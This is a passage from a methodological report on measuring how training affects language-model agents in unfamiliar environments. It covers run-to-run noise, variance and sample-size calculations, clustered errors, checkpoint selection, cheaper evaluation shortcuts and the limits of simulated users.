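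- **Training seeds:** the seed fixes random choices such as the order of the training data, so two runs of the same recipe produce different agents.

The same agent can score differently each time it runs a benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation. In one example, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, and then the agent planned to "search for" a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source in the other. In the first run it looked in a single file and failed, while in the second it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

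The standard deviation between their runs was typically about 1.5 points. With 100 tasks instead of 500, similar noise would give a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, and averaging eight attempts per task would reduce it to 1.2. Xi and colleagues use eight attempts, so variation between attempts is probably not their main source of error. Scores on a single task can vary much more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, reports that one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

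Training seeds can affect scores much more out of distribution than in-domain. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. On sentences with the subject and object swapped, their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

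Recent results for larger models are less extreme. *DAGent* (2026) trained research agents with RL and found standard deviations below 1.6 points across three seeds. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where coding agents try to improve a 4-billion-parameter model, most standard deviations on the generalisation tests were between 1 and 3 points, but one was 6.9. Averaging over several tests reduces this noise. *SD-Search* (2026) retrained search agents with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.8 points in the average score of its RL agents. This was slightly more than for an agent trained with SFT.

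### The variance of a mean held-out gain

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a test score into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to randomness in the answers. The same reasoning extends to all four sources:

Var(mean held-out gain) = σ²_env / E + σ²_task / (E × T) + σ²_attempt / (E × T × a × s) + σ²_seed / s

As in the cost formula, E is the number of test environments, T the number of tasks in each, a the number of attempts each trained agent makes per task, and s the number of training seeds. Each σ² is the variance that one source adds to the gain. For example, σ²_env measures how much the true gain varies between environments.

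The formula assumes that the sources are independent and that the base model makes as many attempts as all the trained agents together. It also leaves out the effect of seeds that help in one environment and hurt in another, which would add a term divided by E × s.

T appears only in the second and third terms, so adding tasks to the same four environments can shrink those terms almost to zero but leaves σ²_env / 4 unchanged. The extra tasks make the estimate of the gain in those four environments more accurate, but they give no information about the gain in a fifth environment.

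### A worked example: training in BabyAI

After Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in BabyAI, its scores changed by −18.34 points in WebShop, −1.78 in SearchQA, +5.62 in TextCraft and +1.57 in ALFWorld. The mean change across these four environments is −3.23 points, with a standard deviation of about 10.5 and a standard error of about 5.3.

With only four values, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the mean, instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from about −20 to +13.5 points. These four results are compatible with BabyAI training being either very harmful or very helpful on average in other environments. Without WebShop, the mean would be +1.8.

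A sample-size formula gives the number of environments needed to do better. Suppose an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a true mean change of 3 points, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. Using environments where Miller's version has questions, the number is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 10.5² / 3² ≈ 96

The table repeats both calculations for all five of the 7B agents.

| Trained in | Mean held-out change | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Environments needed to detect 3 points |
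|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +4.7 | 6.3 | −5.3 to +14.8 | 35 |
| SearchQA | +5.9 | 12.6 | −14.2 to +26.0 | 139 |
| TextCraft | +6.7 | 4.6 | −0.6 to +13.9 | 18 |
| ALFWorld | +3.1 | 3.5 | −2.5 to +8.7 | 11 |
| BabyAI | −3.2 | 10.5 | −20.0 to +13.5 | 96 |

All five intervals include zero. The interval for the overall mean gain of 3.4 points also includes zero, running from −2.4 to +9.3 if each test environment counts as one observation. The average gain is therefore weak evidence that RL helps in environments outside the study.

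Fewer environments are enough when the score changes are more similar. When Liu and colleagues trained their SFT checkpoint in ALFWorld, it lost 7.8, 4.3 and 8.0 points in the other three environments. The interval for the mean change is −11.9 to −1.5, which excludes zero. But three changes can be similar by chance, and the SFT data had covered two of those environments.

#### What the calculation assumes

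The most important assumption is that the test environments are a random sample of the environments the claim is about. No study of this kind draws them at random. Researchers choose environments that are public, run quickly and have reliable scoring, and training may affect an agent's performance differently in these environments than in a company's internal software. Adding more environments of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting this bias.

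The standard deviation is also very uncertain because it comes from only four values. If the changes follow a normal distribution, its true value could plausibly be between 6 and 39 points, which would require between about 31 and 1,340 environments. The normal distribution is also doubtful, because one change is a loss of 18 points and the other three are small. The estimate of 96 environments is therefore best read as "dozens, and perhaps hundreds".

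Finally, the calculation leaves out variation between training seeds. Xi and colleagues average over attempts but don't report repeated training runs. If the mean held-out gain had a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, detecting a 3-point change would take at least four seeds, even with unlimited environments. If the standard deviation were only 0.8 points, as in *SD-Search*, one seed could be enough.

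A claim about language models in general needs several base models as well as several fine-tuning runs, because repeating the fine-tuning doesn't show how a different base model would behave. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) took 43 models pre-trained with different seeds and fine-tuned each one ten times. The pre-training seed explained about 74% of the variance in generalisation.

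### Clustered standard errors

The four environments in the BabyAI example contain 900 test tasks, and the agent attempted each one eight times. Treating the tasks as 900 independent observations would give a much narrower interval, but that precision would be misleading because results on tasks in the same environment tend to rise or fall together. If BabyAI training leaves an agent unable to write valid WebShop actions, it will probably fail most of the 200 WebShop tasks for the same reason.

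Statisticians call such a group a cluster. A clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction make it larger. If the tasks in a cluster always had the same score, the cluster would count as one observation, and if their scores were unrelated, the result would equal the ordinary standard error. Miller applied the method to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

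The correction could be just as large for agents. Xi and colleagues do not report changes on individual tasks. If these had a standard deviation of 40 points after averaging the eight attempts, ignoring the clusters would give a standard error of 1.5 points and an interval of −6.2 to −0.3, which would look like reliable evidence of harm. Treating each environment as one observation gives the standard error of 5.3 and the interval of −20 to +13.5.

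Under the same assumption, even unlimited tasks in the four environments would reduce the standard error only from 5.3 to 5.0, whereas eight environments of the original size would reduce it to 3.7. The experimenter could instead use the same 7,200 rollouts on 36 environments, with 200 tasks in each and one attempt per task. Even if single attempts raised the standard deviation on each task to 60 points, the standard error would be about 1.8. The experimenter would still have to find or build the other 32 environments, which is often the expensive part.

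Environments can form clusters too. Suppose a developer tests an agent in 12 families of eight similar environments, such as eight online shops. If the gains within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the 96 environments provide only about as much evidence as 21 independent ones. A generator that produces hundreds of variations on one design therefore adds less evidence than the same number of independent environments would.

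### Paired comparison with the base model

The trained agent and the base model should attempt the same tasks, so that the experimenter can subtract one score from the other on each task. The same tasks tend to be hard for both models, and subtraction removes this shared difficulty from the error.

Pairing by environment matters even more, because some environments are much easier than others. The base 7B model scored 67.0 in BabyAI but only 26.6 in ALFWorld. If we compared the average scores of the base model and the agent trained in TextCraft as if they had been tested in unrelated environments, the standard error of the difference would be 14.7 points. Subtracting the base model's score from the agent's in each environment before averaging reduces it to 2.3 points.

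*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that pairing and averaging over repeated answers let an evaluation detect smaller differences between models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two models could detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing reduced this threshold to 8 points, and adding averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4. *evalci* (2026) provides a free Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

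A shared baseline also introduces a shared error into the rows of a transfer matrix. If the base model scored 3 points too low by chance on the 90 BabyAI tasks, every agent's BabyAI gain would be 3 points too high. Improvements by four agents on BabyAI are therefore not four independent findings. Extra attempts by the base model take little compute for their benefit, because they reduce this error in every row.

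### Choosing a checkpoint by its OOD score

Training produces a series of checkpoints. Reporting the one with the best held-out score biases the result upwards, because that score is probably high partly by chance.

If ten checkpoints are equally good and noise gives their measured scores a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.1 points above the true value on average. This bias is nearly as large as the mean held-out gain of 3.4 points in the five-environment study. It is smaller when the checkpoints share most of their errors, as neighbouring ones often do.

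Selecting among training seeds has the same problem. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on one task. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores did only 0.09% better than average on the test set, so most of their advantage on the validation set was luck.

Averaging the last four checkpoints, as Liu and colleagues do, avoids this bias and reduces noise. In an example from Wang, two training runs were only 1.7 standard errors apart on SWE-bench Verified when he compared single checkpoints, but 3.5 apart, a clear difference, when he averaged five consecutive ones.

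An experimenter can also choose a checkpoint by fixing the number of training steps in advance, by using the in-domain validation score, or by setting aside some environments for validation and keeping others for the final test. In-domain selection is fair but imperfect. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, in-distribution accuracy had a correlation of only 0.51 with generalisation. Separate validation environments are better in principle, but it is hard to set one aside when a study has only four environments.

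#### DomainBed

Researchers working on image classifiers met this problem years earlier. In domain generalisation, they train a model on several kinds of data, such as photographs and paintings, and then test it on another kind, such as sketches. By 2020, researchers had proposed many algorithms for this, but had tested them with different datasets, network designs and ways of choosing the final model.

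*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a shared testbed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for selecting a model. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training data, matched the state of the art when implemented carefully. Much of the published progress had apparently come from differences in tuning and model selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose the final model.

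DomainBed also recommended that researchers disclose any use of the test domain for selection, but its rules did not settle how to select well. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) found that checkpoints with high validation accuracy on the training domains often did badly on the test domain. The paper suggests that this is one reason existing methods score lower in DomainBed, and it proposes a different selection rule. Some of the lost gains may therefore have been real but achievable only by looking at the test data, which makes them no use to a developer who can't test in the deployment environment.

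Studies of agents should also give a new training method and its baseline the same tuning budget and selection rule. If researchers try ten versions of the new method and one of the baseline, the new method has ten chances to score well by luck.

### Procgen: how many levels before the gap closes?

An agent needs enough variety in its training environments to generalise, which is a separate requirement from having enough test environments to measure generalisation accurately. The best-known measurements of how much variety training needs come from small game-playing networks trained from scratch.

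*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Agents overfitted substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and the gap between training and test scores was still noticeable with 16,000.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on levels drawn from the full range. The agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

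In another experiment, the agents always played the same levels in the same order, and they got through the first several in most games. Their scores fell sharply when the researchers shuffled the order, because the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to other levels. If developers train on an agent benchmark's fixed list of tasks, high scores on that list could hide the same failure.

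Training on 10,000 levels took too much computation to repeat for every new algorithm, so Cobbe and colleagues recommended a standard test with 500 training levels, or 200 in an easier version. This became the usual protocol. It deliberately leaves a gap between training and test performance so that better algorithms have room to improve. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still describes significant gaps in all 16 games with state-of-the-art algorithms. A 2020 competition described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) added four unpublished games to its evaluations so that entrants could not tune their algorithms on every test game.

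The figure of 10,000 probably doesn't carry over to language-model agents, because they have already learned a great deal in pretraining. Xi and colleagues trained on only 444 TextCraft tasks, and the 7B model's score on new tasks rose by 47 points. A Procgen level is also closer to a task than to an environment, because the rules and controls stay the same throughout a game. Training on thousands of levels closed the gap within one game, but the experiment did not test whether an agent trained in one game could play another.

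### Is there a population of environments to sample from?

One objection to all these calculations is that nobody can list or sample from "all environments an agent might meet". In Procgen, the generator defines the population of levels, so a random sample is easy to draw, but no such generator exists for websites, offices and laboratories. Miller's method assumes that the questions come from a hypothetical, infinite population, which is harder to accept for four hand-picked environments than for thousands of similar questions. On this view, an interval of −20 to +13.5 describes a population that doesn't exist.

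The objection is sound, but it weakens the general claim more than the statistics. If there is no population to sample from, four environments can't support a claim about unfamiliar environments in general. Researchers can instead limit the claim to a named set of environments, for example "after training in BabyAI, this model scores lower on average in WebShop, SearchQA, TextCraft and ALFWorld". The formula then no longer needs a term for variation between environments, because the claim covers every environment in the set.

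The other three sources of variation remain. With the assumed spread of 40 points per task, the interval for the named claim is −6.2 to −0.3, the same interval that was misleading as evidence about environments in general. It applies only to the agent that Xi and colleagues trained. It has to include seed variation to cover other runs of the same recipe. If seed variation has a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval widens to −8.1 to +1.7 and the evidence of harm is no longer clear.

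Wang notes that if the claim concerns only a fixed list of tasks in fixed environments, the only variation that matters is the noise in the model's predictions. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs this case needs. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents on the same 500 tasks takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

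A narrower claim can also describe a clearer result than the average does. Xi and colleagues saw the WebShop loss in other runs too. When they added BabyAI training, the WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0 for the agent first trained in TextCraft, from 34.3 to 25.7 for the one first trained in ALFWorld, and from 47.1 to 44.4 for the one first trained in SearchQA. An agent first trained in WebShop lost only 0.1 points. These runs support the narrow claim that BabyAI training tends to damage this model's WebShop performance unless the model has already trained in WebShop. They give much weaker support to any claim about unfamiliar environments.

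A developer who needs a broader claim can first define a population, such as the 300 internal applications a company uses, and draw test environments from it at random. The interval then applies to those 300 applications, and whether it also applies to another company's software is a matter of judgement.

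## Can testing be made cheaper without changing the answer?

Cheaper tests can often show which of two agents is better, but they measure the size of a generalisation gap less reliably. Developers can drop more than half of a benchmark's tasks and still rank agents in nearly the same order, although raw scores on the remaining tasks may be off by 10 points or more. Most of the evidence comes from commercial agents of 2025 and early 2026 on public leaderboards, and the main studies did not test the same model before and after fine-tuning. The savings may therefore not carry over to the small open models in transfer studies or to the newest frontier systems.

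### Keeping the tasks of middling difficulty

Ndzomga proposes testing new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. A task separates two agents only if one solves it and the other doesn't. If five out of ten agents solve a task, it separates 5 × 5 = 25 of the 45 possible pairs. If only one agent solves it, the task separates nine pairs, and if all or none do, it separates none. When a fraction p of the agents solve a task, the number of separated pairs is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5.

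Item response theory, a statistical theory of exam questions, leads to the same expression. In its simplest model, an agent of ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)). As ability rises, this probability changes at a rate of p(1 − p). A single pass or fail also has a variance of p(1 − p). Fisher information, which measures how much one result reveals about ability, is the squared rate of change divided by the variance:

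[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

This equals 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.21 at p = 0.3 or 0.7, but less than 0.05 at p = 0.05.

Ndzomga tried the filter on eight agent benchmarks. One, SciCode, had only four tasks in the 30–70% band, too few for the method to work. On each of the other seven, the filter removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks, and the mean rank correlation with the full benchmark, where 1 means an identical order, was between 0.90 and 0.98. Random subsets of the same size did nearly as well on some benchmarks, but an unlucky draw could lower the correlation to 0.54. Choosing the hardest tasks was the worst strategy, because nearly every agent failed them.

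The method needs results from at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and closer to fifteen for stable selection. It therefore suits an established benchmark better than a new environment built for one transfer study.

### Why a good ranking can give a bad gap

Ndzomga also tested how well a subset predicts each agent's full score. The measure is R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average score for every agent. Using the best selection method for each benchmark, the results were:

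| Agents to predict | Rank correlation | R² for scores |
|---|---|---|
| One agent left out at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Agents with an unfamiliar harness | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The fall to 0.54 may be partly an artefact. A random fifth of the agents contains no new kind of agent, and on a benchmark with 13 agents it includes only two or three, too few for a stable R². The fall to 0.65 is more relevant to fine-tuning because it involves agents that differ systematically from the earlier ones.

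Rankings are more robust than generalisation gaps because shifting or stretching all the scores together doesn't change their order. If every agent scores 10 points too low, for example, the ranking stays the same. A generalisation gap depends on differences between scores, so stretching the scores in one environment changes it.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 30 are easy for earlier agents, 40 mid-range and 30 hard. The base model solves all the easy tasks and 16 of the mid-range ones, for a score of 46%. After fine-tuning, it solves 24 mid-range tasks and scores 54%. The gain is 8 points on the full benchmark but 20 points on the mid-range subset, where the score rises from 40% to 60%. In another environment where 80 of 100 tasks are mid-range, the same 20-point gain on the subset would mean 16 points on the full benchmark. An experimenter who saw only the subset scores would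 conclude that training had helped equally in both environments.

The filter can also get the direction wrong if fine-tuning damages basic skills:

| Tasks | Number | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for earlier agents | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Mid-range | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Hard | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Full benchmark | 100 | 46 (46%) | 42 (42%) |

The agent is now worse overall, but its mid-range score still rises by 20 points. Such damage is plausible, because an agent that can no longer write valid actions would fail easy tasks as well as hard ones. Xi and colleagues suspect that this happened in WebShop after BabyAI training.

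Ndzomga recommends reporting rankings, or using a regression to convert subset results into full scores. But the regression is fitted to results from earlier agents, nearly all of which could do the easy tasks, so its estimates would not reflect that this agent no longer can.

In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) measured the error in raw scores without such a regression. They kept a fifth of the tasks in each of ten benchmark settings. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing the tasks closest to a 50% pass rate misstated an agent's success rate by a median of 12.6 points, compared with 3.3 for random sampling. Random sampling was more accurate in eight of the ten settings.

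The best method for estimating scores was to sort tasks into categories, such as the software project they came from and the length of their description, and pick from each category in turn. This reduced the error on SWE-bench Verified to 1.8 points. For one agent, GPT-5.2 Codex, it cut the cost from $225 to $47 with an error of 0.8 points. But on a set of programming-contest problems, it was off by 13.8 points, compared with only 4.2 for random sampling. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for agents that operate computers, instead looks for a subset on which earlier agents' scores have the same distribution as on the full benchmark.

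### Fine-tuning changes which tasks are hard

Nearly all these methods rely on results from other agents, and a fine-tuned agent may have unusual strengths and weaknesses. After Xi and colleagues trained their 7B model in ALFWorld, most of the tasks there that had been moderately difficult for it must have become easy, so they would no longer distinguish well between trained agents. Ndzomga warns that a large jump in capability can quickly invalidate a selection of tasks, and recommends running the full benchmark again when that happens.

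Experiments on ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks suggest that shortened tests can be less reliable for models that are stronger or newer than those used to design the tests. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) selected questions using weaker models, then tested the strongest 30% of models. All but one of the structured selection methods did worse than the average score on a random sample of questions. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which predicts scores on some benchmarks from scores on others, found that newly released models on one leaderboard were harder to predict than randomly chosen ones.

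An experimenter could estimate difficulty from agents fine-tuned from the same base model, which are probably more similar to the agent under test. The attempts used to choose tasks must then be separate from those used to measure the gain. Otherwise, a task could enter the subset because the base model solved it by luck, and the base model's score would be too high.

### Stopping rollouts early

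Choosing fewer tasks doesn't reduce the cost of each rollout. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reduces that cost by stopping a rollout once its outcome seems clear. In one of the paper's examples, an agent fixed a bug at step 23 and then spent 22 more steps testing the correct solution.

They trained two classifiers on more than 21,000 rollouts with known outcomes, one to recognise success and the other to recognise failure. After each step, the classifiers use features such as error messages, repeated actions and how long ago the agent last edited a file. If either one's confidence is high enough, the rollout ends and the predicted outcome becomes the score. The classifiers are small sets of decision trees that run in under a millisecond, so they add almost nothing to the cost.

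Shi and colleagues simulated the arrival of a new agent by withholding each agent's rollouts from training and then predicting its outcomes. For Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they also ran two stricter tests. One withheld every rollout that used the same model as the agent, and the other withheld every rollout that used the same harness.

| Benchmark | Withheld from training | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Mean error in an agent's score |
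|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The agent | 26.0% | 32.7% | 1.1 points |
| Toolathlon | The agent | 23.0% | 44.1% | 0.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench | Its model | 25.4% | 42.7% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench | Its harness | 17.7% | 29.2% | 2.0 points |

Predictions in the first row were 95% accurate. Rankings also changed little, with correlations of at least 0.959 across the four tests. The errors are small partly because Shi and colleagues chose the confidence threshold for each test after seeing which thresholds kept the mean error to about 2 points. With a looser threshold on SWE-bench Verified, the saving in steps rose to 63% and the error to 4.1 points.

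#### Would the predictor work for a fine-tuned agent?

The harness results are a reason for caution. When the predictor had never seen an agent's harness, its predictions of success were right only 61% to 69% of the time at the three lowest thresholds, while its predictions of failure were right 87% to 92% of the time. Shi and colleagues suggest that a harness sets the rhythm of a rollout, so an unfamiliar one disrupts the behaviour the predictor relies on.

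Fine-tuning can change that behaviour too. An agent trained to imitate successful experts may copy their actions without solving the task. In the sandbox study by Lv and colleagues, for example, the SFT agent often carried on after a failed tool call as if the call had worked. A predictor trained on other agents might score this as progress. Shi and colleagues did not test agents before and after fine-tuning, so how often this error would occur is unknown.

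Early stopping lowers some agents' scores more than others', so the error may not cancel out when the score before training is subtracted from the score after. With only the failure classifier in use on Terminal-Bench, scores fell by 2.0 points on average but by 4.6 for one agent. If the errors before and after training differed by 2 or 3 points, that difference would be about as large as the average held-out gain of 3.4 points that Xi and colleagues found.

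A transfer study could check for this by running a random share of the base model's and the trained agent's rollouts to completion and comparing the predictions with the real outcomes. It could also keep the predictor's examples up to date. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which stops rollouts early during RL, lets the first batch of attempts at each new task finish and uses them as the reference for later attempts. It also tries starting with completed rollouts from a different, larger model.

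Early stopping also loses information about why agents fail, which *DynSTEER* (2026) criticises. If a rollout ends at step 10, evaluators can't see the mistake the agent would have made at step 20. Shi and colleagues themselves recommend full runs for any score that others will cite.

In principle, a developer could combine early stopping with fewer tasks. Ndzomga's filter removes a median of 58% of the tasks, and if early stopping then removed 26% of the remaining steps, about 31% of the original work would be left. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the filter keeps the tasks whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

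### Testing without running the agent

The tests that need the fewest resources don't run the agent, so they need no environment. After SFT, a developer can calculate the model's loss on expert trajectories that were not in the training data. A lower loss means the model gives the expert's actions more probability and so imitates the expert better, but this doesn't always make it a better agent.

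Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on successful trajectories from two larger models. They tested it on WorkArena, a set of tasks in the workplace software ServiceNow, and on MiniWoB, a collection of toy web pages. They varied the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step, and tracked how well the model imitated the larger models and how well it performed the tasks.

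On new versions of WorkArena tasks the agent had trained on, the learning rate with the worst imitation score produced the highest success rate, so choosing the model with the lowest loss would have meant rejecting the best agent. On entirely new tasks, all the learning rates ended with similar imitation scores, but one of the agents had lost almost all ability to do tasks on either benchmark.

Caccia and colleagues read the failing agent's rollouts to find out what had happened. The agent did best after 5,120 training samples. By 10,240, it had stopped writing out its reasoning and completed only one task. On a task that involved changing the current user, it always began by clicking an element called "a324", which it had copied from an example in the prompt.

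The loss can miss such failures because it is an average over many predictions, so one bad opening click hardly affects it, even though that click can ruin the whole rollout. The loss also leaves out situations that follow from the agent's own mistakes. Even a handful of rollouts would have revealed the repeated click. The study shows that loss can't replace measuring task success, but it doesn't establish that loss is always misleading, because it covers only one small model with two training runs per setting.

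Another shortcut is to predict missing benchmark scores from the ones already available. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) did this for 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the known scores count as predictions with zero error.

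The method assumes that models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. Fine-tuning in a single environment can break this relationship. An agent that has gained 65 points in ALFWorld would look like a much stronger model in general, and the method would probably overestimate its scores elsewhere because it assumes the transfer that the experimenter is trying to measure.

### A small screen before the full test

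In staged testing, evaluators run a small test first, then use the rest of the budget where the result is still unclear. Hugging Face describes an early version for language models, Flash-HELM, which runs a rough test on every model and a detailed one only on the top-ranked models. On question-and-answer benchmarks, methods of this kind can cut computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same ranking. For agents, the largest reduction Hugging Face reports is a factor of 2 to 3.5.

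How much staging saves depends on how clear the differences between agents are. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed published results as if the tester had seen only some of the tasks. After each partial run, Huang used a statistical rule to either judge which of two agents was better or leave the comparison unresolved. Huang counted a partial run as sufficient if it led to few wrong decisions, covered every group of tasks and left at most a quarter of comparisons unresolved.

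| Benchmark | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| AppWorld (using everyday apps) | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | More than 95% |

How many tasks are needed also depends on how large a difference the tester needs to detect. If the tester only wants to know whether A beats B by more than 10 points, 35% of SWE-bench Lite is enough.

When a subset of tasks leaves a comparison unresolved, the remaining tasks can be run. On AppWorld, running 15% of the tasks leaves about 21% of comparisons unresolved, so the expected share of tasks run is 0.15 + 0.21 × 0.85, or about a third. On SWE-bench Verified, running a quarter of the tasks leaves 94% of comparisons unresolved, so testing in two stages would save only about 5% of task runs.

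Running the cheapest tasks first saves money but can change the answer. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but always under-represented some kinds of task. Two comparisons had a true difference of more than 10 points, and this method got both wrong. The test included only four agents, but the problem is likely to be general, because cheap tasks tend to be short and similar.

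A transfer study could use a screen to choose which environments get full runs. Suppose there are 20 test environments with 200 tasks each. Running 40 random tasks in each environment takes 800 rollouts per agent. Completing the other 160 tasks in the five environments with the most worrying results takes 800 more. The total is 1,600 rollouts per agent instead of 4,000.

If the change on individual tasks has a standard deviation of 40 points, as assumed in the previous section, a screen of 40 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. It would probably detect a loss as large as the 18 points in WebShop after BabyAI training, but not a change of 3 points. The average gain must still include the 15 environments without full runs. Leaving them out would make transfer look worse than it is, because the other five were chosen for their poor results. Some of those poor results will be due to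 chance, so the full runs should be judged only on the 160 new tasks.

### Reusing other people's runs

The studies by Ndzomga, Huang, Asgari and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues all relied on published records of agents' results. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, so their results can't be reused this way. Ndzomga asks benchmark operators to release one file with a row for each pairing of agent and task, giving the outcome, model, harness and date. Hugging Face describes a project called Every Eval Ever, which provides a common format for such records and tools that convert existing logs. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive run twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined.

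Shared logs could also make it easier to compare studies that report different metrics, as the two main transfer studies do for WebShop. If a log included the partial-credit score of every rollout, anyone could calculate the success rate from it, because a success is a rollout with full marks.

The base model's results are the most reusable part of a transfer study, because every trained agent has to be compared with its base model. But another group can reuse them only with the same model version, harness, turn limit and tasks. The prompt matters too. Lu and colleagues found a 20-point effect of prompting in WebShop, so reusing a baseline that was run with a different prompt could create or hide a gain much larger than the usual held-out effect.

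### Which saving suits which question?

For ranking, such as choosing the best of ten training recipes, testing only on mid-range tasks and stopping early are both reasonable. The recipes should start from the same base model, and the developer should run the two or three leaders on the full benchmark, including the easy tasks.

To measure the **size of a gap**, it is safer to test the base model and the trained agent on the same random sample of tasks. A well-chosen subset might give smaller errors in any one environment, but the errors from random sampling have no consistent direction, so they shrink when averaged over environments. With the same 40-point spread, 100 random tasks give a standard error of 4 points in one environment and 1.3 points for the average of ten. Variation in transfer between environments would add to the uncertainty in that average. The bias from mid-range selection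 could remain even with more environments.

**Detecting a severe failure** takes the fewest rollouts. Asgari and colleagues had a language model pick the tasks that looked hardest, and 53% of its choices on SWE-bench Verified exposed a failure, compared with 27% of random ones. This helps find an agent's limits, but the base model would probably fail many of the same tasks. Tasks that the base model almost always solves are better for detecting damage from fine-tuning. If the base model solves 95% of them and the fine-tuned agent solves only 50%, a 20-task test that flags an agent with five or more failures will detect the damage more than 99% of the time. It will wrongly flag an undamaged agent about once in 400 tests.

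## What do synthetic environments leave out of real deployment?

Synthetic environments usually leave out unclear or impatient users, websites that change, unreliable connections, impossible requests and permanent consequences. Their automatic scoring also misses some of what people care about. These omissions can raise scores. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found that an agent succeeded in 63.6% of customer-service conversations with people, but in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers.

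Most of the direct comparisons used commercial models from 2024 to early 2026, so the newest frontier systems may do better. The comparisons also did not test the same agent before and after fine-tuning, so they show how misleading a synthetic score can be, but not whether training in a synthetic environment makes the problem worse.

### Simulated users

In tests of customer-service agents, a language model usually plays the customer. In tau-bench, the simulated customer has a goal, such as returning an order, and chats with the agent, which can look up and change records in a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the expected state.

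Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customer with 451 people recruited online. They kept the agent (GPT-5.2), the 165 tasks and the scoring the same, and compared the results with those from 31 simulated customers. The agent did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer than with people, probably because the models were easier to deal with. A simulated customer tends to give a full name, email address, order number and order date all at once, whereas a person might begin by asking for help with a return and giving only a first name.

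| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Using a more capable model does not reliably make the simulated customer more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, success rates with GPT-4o as the customer differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points. With the newer GPT-5.1, the difference was 17.2 points. Different groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points, so the best simulators were nearly as close to people on this measure as people were to each other. Describing real customers' habits in GPT-5-mini's prompt made it less like them overall.

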